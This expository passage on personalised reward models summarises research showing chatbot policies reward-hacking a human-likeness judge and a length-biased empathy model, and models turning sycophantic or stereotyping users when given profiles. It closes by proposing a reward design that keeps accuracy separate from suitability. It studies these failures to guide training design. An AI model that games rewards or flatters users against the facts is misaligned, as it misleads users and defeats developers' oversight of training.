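In *Personalized RewardBench*, benchmark accuracy was only weakly related to training results, and a chatbot project shows how the two can diverge. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters. Part of the reward came from a judge that decided whether a human or a language model had written a reply, and the chatbot earned a point when the verdict was "human".

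One judge was trained on replies alone, and another on replies together with the conversation before them. The table shows how often each judge correctly told human text from machine text, in percent.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Reply and conversation | 89.5 | 31.3 |

The hard cases were strange replies from an earlier attempt, in which a policy had learned to fool an off-the-shelf language model used as the judge. The judge that did not see the conversation was much better at recognising these replies. When used in training, however, it led to severe reward hacking, where the policy raised its score without doing the job better. The policy's replies sounded natural but lacked logical consistency. The team could use only the judge that saw the conversation, even though the other judge scored better in both columns.

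The likely reason is that the table doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense in its conversation. The reply "ugh, Mondays, what are you having for lunch?" sounds perfectly human on its own, even if the user has just written that their dog has died. A judge that sees only the reply can't penalise the mismatch, so the policy can ignore the user's message without lowering its score. To train the other judge to detect such mismatches, Zhang, Sun and colleagues swapped the users' final messages between conversations and left the replies unchanged.

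The account of this comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. The low score on the hard cases is also a concern, because the same tricks might have reappeared with longer training.

The project's other reward, for empathy, had a similar problem. A reward model that gave each reply a single score was 98% accurate on test data. When the team trained a policy on it, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. The reward model had learned to reward length because the better replies in its training data were usually longer. Scoring each reply against a fixed reference answer delayed this reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it.

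### When information about the user makes answers worse

*Echo-N1* shows the cost of leaving context out. Adding it has costs too, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found when they tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories of past conversations, and with both. The 3,000 test questions covered three risks:

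- **Irrelevant personalisation.** The model brings up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. Asked about GDP by a retired police officer, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it to crime statistics.
- **Narrowed options.** The model leaves out suggestions that would have been useful to this user.
- **Sycophancy.** The model agrees with a user who is in the wrong, or slants an evaluation towards the user's opinion.

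Another language model, GPT-5.1, judged most of the answers. Six human annotators checked a sample of its judgments and agreed 84% to 90% of the time. The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
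| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both kinds of context, the scores fell by about 46, 42 and 62 points. Some of the fall in the top row was unavoidable, because a model given no information about the user can't mention irrelevant details about them. Wang and colleagues also wrote the memories to resemble the topic of the question without helping to answer it, so the results probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use.

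The narrowing followed stereotypes. When asked for ways to earn extra income, the models steered women towards crafts and did not suggest consulting to people in poor health. User profiles also lowered accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by up to 4.3%, even though the right answers did not depend on the user.

In the test of agreement with users' mistakes, models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the community had decided that the poster had. Gemini 2.5 Flash took the user's side 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding one increased this by a reported 19.5%. In the test of slanted evaluations, reversing the opinion in the profile made 94.8% of the answers switch sides. A model that does this would do well on a reversed-pair test, but it is a failure here because the user had asked a neutral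 question, such as how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy.

Asking the models to first consider whether they needed the personal information mainly helped them avoid irrelevant details. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding such details rose from 16 to 91, but its score for including useful options rose only from 31 to 39, compared with 83 without context. GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, still far below its score of 99.5 without context.

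Annotators also rated the usefulness of the assistants' answers from 1 to 5. In the sycophancy test, adding a profile cut the resistance score by 56 points, while average usefulness rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.1. The systems tested were assistants rather than reward models, but a reward model trained on such ratings would not learn to score the slanted answers lower.

### Flattery and standards that stay fixed

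One objection to the whole idea of reward models that depend on the situation is that the better they predict what each person prefers, the more they reward telling people what they want to hear.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose half of the people who ask about Hegel admire his work and half dislike it, and that 80% of each group prefer an answer slanted their way. A reward model without access to the user's opinion scores the two slanted answers equally, because each wins half of the comparisons. A reward model given the opinion predicts preferences more accurately, and it scores the answer that agrees with the user 1.39 higher. With β at 0.5, training on that score multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 16, so a policy that started with even odds would agree with the user 94% of the time.

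One reply is that the situation should change some standards but not others. A lawyer and a class of teenagers need different wording and detail, but both should get an accurate definition of armed robbery. The facts of a situation can still change which answer is accurate. For example, the right dose of a painkiller depends on whether the patient is a dog or a person, regardless of what dose the owner hopes to hear.

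Tone should depend on the situation, and sometimes on more than the user's stated wishes. Wang and colleagues point out that adapting to a user's emotional state may be welcome from a companion chatbot, although their test counts it as irrelevant in an answer to a factual question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues add that people can't always say what they need. Someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may prefer calm, practical advice when under stress.

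A training objective could keep accuracy separate from what suits the situation. The design below is an inference from these studies, and none of them tested it:

reward = A(x, f, y) × σ(s(x, c, y))

x is the request and y is the answer. A is 1 if the answer passes an accuracy check and 0 if it fails. The check uses f, the facts that affect what is true, such as the patient's species, but not the user's opinions. The score s measures how well the answer suits the full context, c. The function σ puts s on a scale from 0 to 1 so that it can safely be multiplied by A.

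Multiplying suitability by accuracy stops a false answer from scoring well because it is pleasing. Suppose a false but flattering answer scores 3 for suitability and an accurate one scores 1. If the developer added a point for accuracy, the false answer would still win by 3 to 2. With multiplication, the false answer gets 0 and the accurate one gets 0.73. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained their empathy judge in a similar way, multiplying the quality of its reasoning by whether its verdict was right. When they rewarded the verdict alone, the reward quickly levelled off and results on held-out data then got worse.

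The developer could also train s only on pairs where both answers are accurate, so that it never learns how much inaccuracy people will accept in return for agreement. Each part needs its own test. Reversing the user's opinion should leave A unchanged, while changing the audience from lawyers to teenagers should often change which answer s scores higher.

The accuracy check will also make errors, and the policy will produce false answers that pass it. If the check wrongly passes 2% of false answers, and all 16 answers in a best-of-16 search are false, the chance that at least one passes is 28%.

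An accuracy check also misses slant and omission. An unfair assessment of Hegel may contain no false statements, and an accurate list of jobs may leave out consulting. For requests like these, the developer could also hide the user's opinions from s, and check whether the answer omits anything useful that the policy includes when it writes without a profile. That comparison would have to allow for users who want a short list or only one suggestion.
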